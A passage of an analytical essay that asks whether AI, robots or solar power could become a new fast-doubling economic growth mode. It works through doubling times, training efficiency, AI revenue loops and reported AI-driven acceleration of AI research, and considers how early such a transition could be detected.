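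The same may not be true of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of 26.7 hours, based on METR's chart, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google that are 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

Training efficiency is more like a price than a quantity of output, because it measures how much computing is needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability rises with the logarithm of the computing used to train it, with a slope of 0.168, and that better methods add 0.297 units a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability then falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Their range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year, which would halve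 the computing needed every nine weeks. Progress used to be slower on at least one early task. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to train an image classifier to a 2012 standard halved every 16 months up to 2019.

As AI models get cheaper to run, the same chips can run more of them. 80,000 Hours estimates that this number has more than tripled each year. If the leading companies' computing power also grows three- to fourfold a year, they can run 9 to 12 times as many AI workers of a given ability each year. This population is the best candidate for an emerging growth mode because it is a count of workers, not a measure of their ability. But it doubles every 3.3 to 3.8 months, or around 15 weeks, which is still much slower than every week or two. Its growth also depends on people continuing to build and pay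 for the chips.

### What makes more of itself

An AI model can copy itself onto an existing chip in moments, but it cannot yet make the chip. 80,000 Hours describes an indirect loop in which AI workers earn revenue that buys more chips, which then run more AI workers. AI companies' revenue has grown four- to fivefold a year, somewhat faster than their computing power, so the loop seems to work. But the revenue doesn't yet cover the costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

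Solar panels and robots are further from being able to reproduce without outside help. Today's panels could in principle supply the energy to double their number in about 13 months. Their number actually doubles every two and a half years, and the factories that make them get their workers and much of their power from elsewhere. Robots help to assemble other robots, but people still do most of the work of expanding the supply chain.

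AI research comes closest to using its own output to speed itself up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research on AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

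*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure of the second, because extra researchers help little if they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. He considers runaway progress far from inevitable.

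Even a strong loop of this kind produces better software, not more factories. 80,000 Hours expects that, without robots, the loop would gradually stop once another AI chip earned less than it cost to make.

### Running into the rest of the economy

Hanson warns against reading too much into fast growth in one part of the economy. Some part is nearly always growing much faster than the whole, and almost every such part slows down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit it. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match.

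Baker's yeast doubles every few hours in a factory vat, but the yeast industry grows only as fast as demand for bread. Small new industries can grow fast for longer because they have more room to grow. Output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, and Denain and Rivière note that the robotic lawn mower industry has been growing by over 300% a year, which is at least as fast. Neither rate is a good guide to how fast an industry would grow once it was a thousand times larger.

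Anthropic is already too large to keep growing at its recent pace for long. Its revenue of $17 billion a quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year, while world output is roughly $120 trillion. If revenue kept doubling every 23 weeks, as it did in the third quarter, it would equal today's world output in less than five years. Growth has already slowed from the second quarter, when revenue rose by about 144%, a doubling time of ten weeks. Revenue also overstates the company's addition to world output, because some of it goes straight to suppliers and some comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival.

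Computing gives a longer precedent. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold between 1971 and 2011, while investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold. That is a doubling every two years for computing power and every nine and a half years for investment. Hanson thought in 2000 that the growth of computer hardware might hint at the next growth mode, but world growth has not sped up since. Either hardware growth was not such a sign, or it was helping to make AI possible and its effect on world growth is delayed.

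Solar power still has room to grow. Panels produce on average perhaps a seventh of their rated capacity, so the 1,865 gigawatts supply less than 2% of the 18 terawatts that people use. Covering all of it would take six more doublings, or about 15 years at the present pace.

### What the absence of a two-week sector means

Suppose a new mode grows at a constant rate and matches the present size of the world economy in 2040. Working backwards gives the size it should have now:

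| Doubling time of the new mode | Doublings from 2026 to 2040 | Yearly output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | about $7 billion |
| 6 months | 28 | about $450,000 |
| 3.6 months | 47 | about $1 |
| 2 weeks | 364 | far less than one atom's worth |

Journals could give two centuries of warning because, at 15 years per doubling, they doubled only about 13 times in that period. A mode that doubled every two weeks would go from $120,000 a year to the size of the world economy in 30 doublings, or 14 months. Nothing doubles every two weeks today, which is good evidence against such a transition in the next year or so but almost no evidence against one in 2040. Someone would first have to build the thing that doubles, since it cannot have been growing unnoticed at that rate for decades.

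The test is more useful for slower modes. A mode that doubles every year and is due in 2040 should already be a business of several billion dollars, and AI is well past that size. If AI revenue kept growing at its present pace, the transition would come by about 2031, so a later transition would mean that growth slows considerably. The figures for 2026 fit a future mode with a doubling time of several months to a year much better than one of two weeks, provided that robots and power stations can eventually keep up with the software.

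Ordinary statistics would be too slow to detect an economy that doubled every two weeks, because output would grow 90-fold between quarterly reports. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly they could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress with their capability scale. Detection usually took two to three months, and the method gave false positives in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

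The time a system takes to copy itself would give earlier warning of rapid growth than its size would. The most useful figure would be how long the most self-sufficient factory needs to build another, published with the share of parts, energy and labour it must bring in from outside. Monthly lead times for chips, transformers and new power plants would show whether its suppliers could keep up. For AI research, the equivalent is how fast models improve with a fixed amount of computing, which companies could report without revealing their methods. If AI is becoming a new growth mode, its share of world spending should also keep rising as it gets cheaper. By contrast, the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000.
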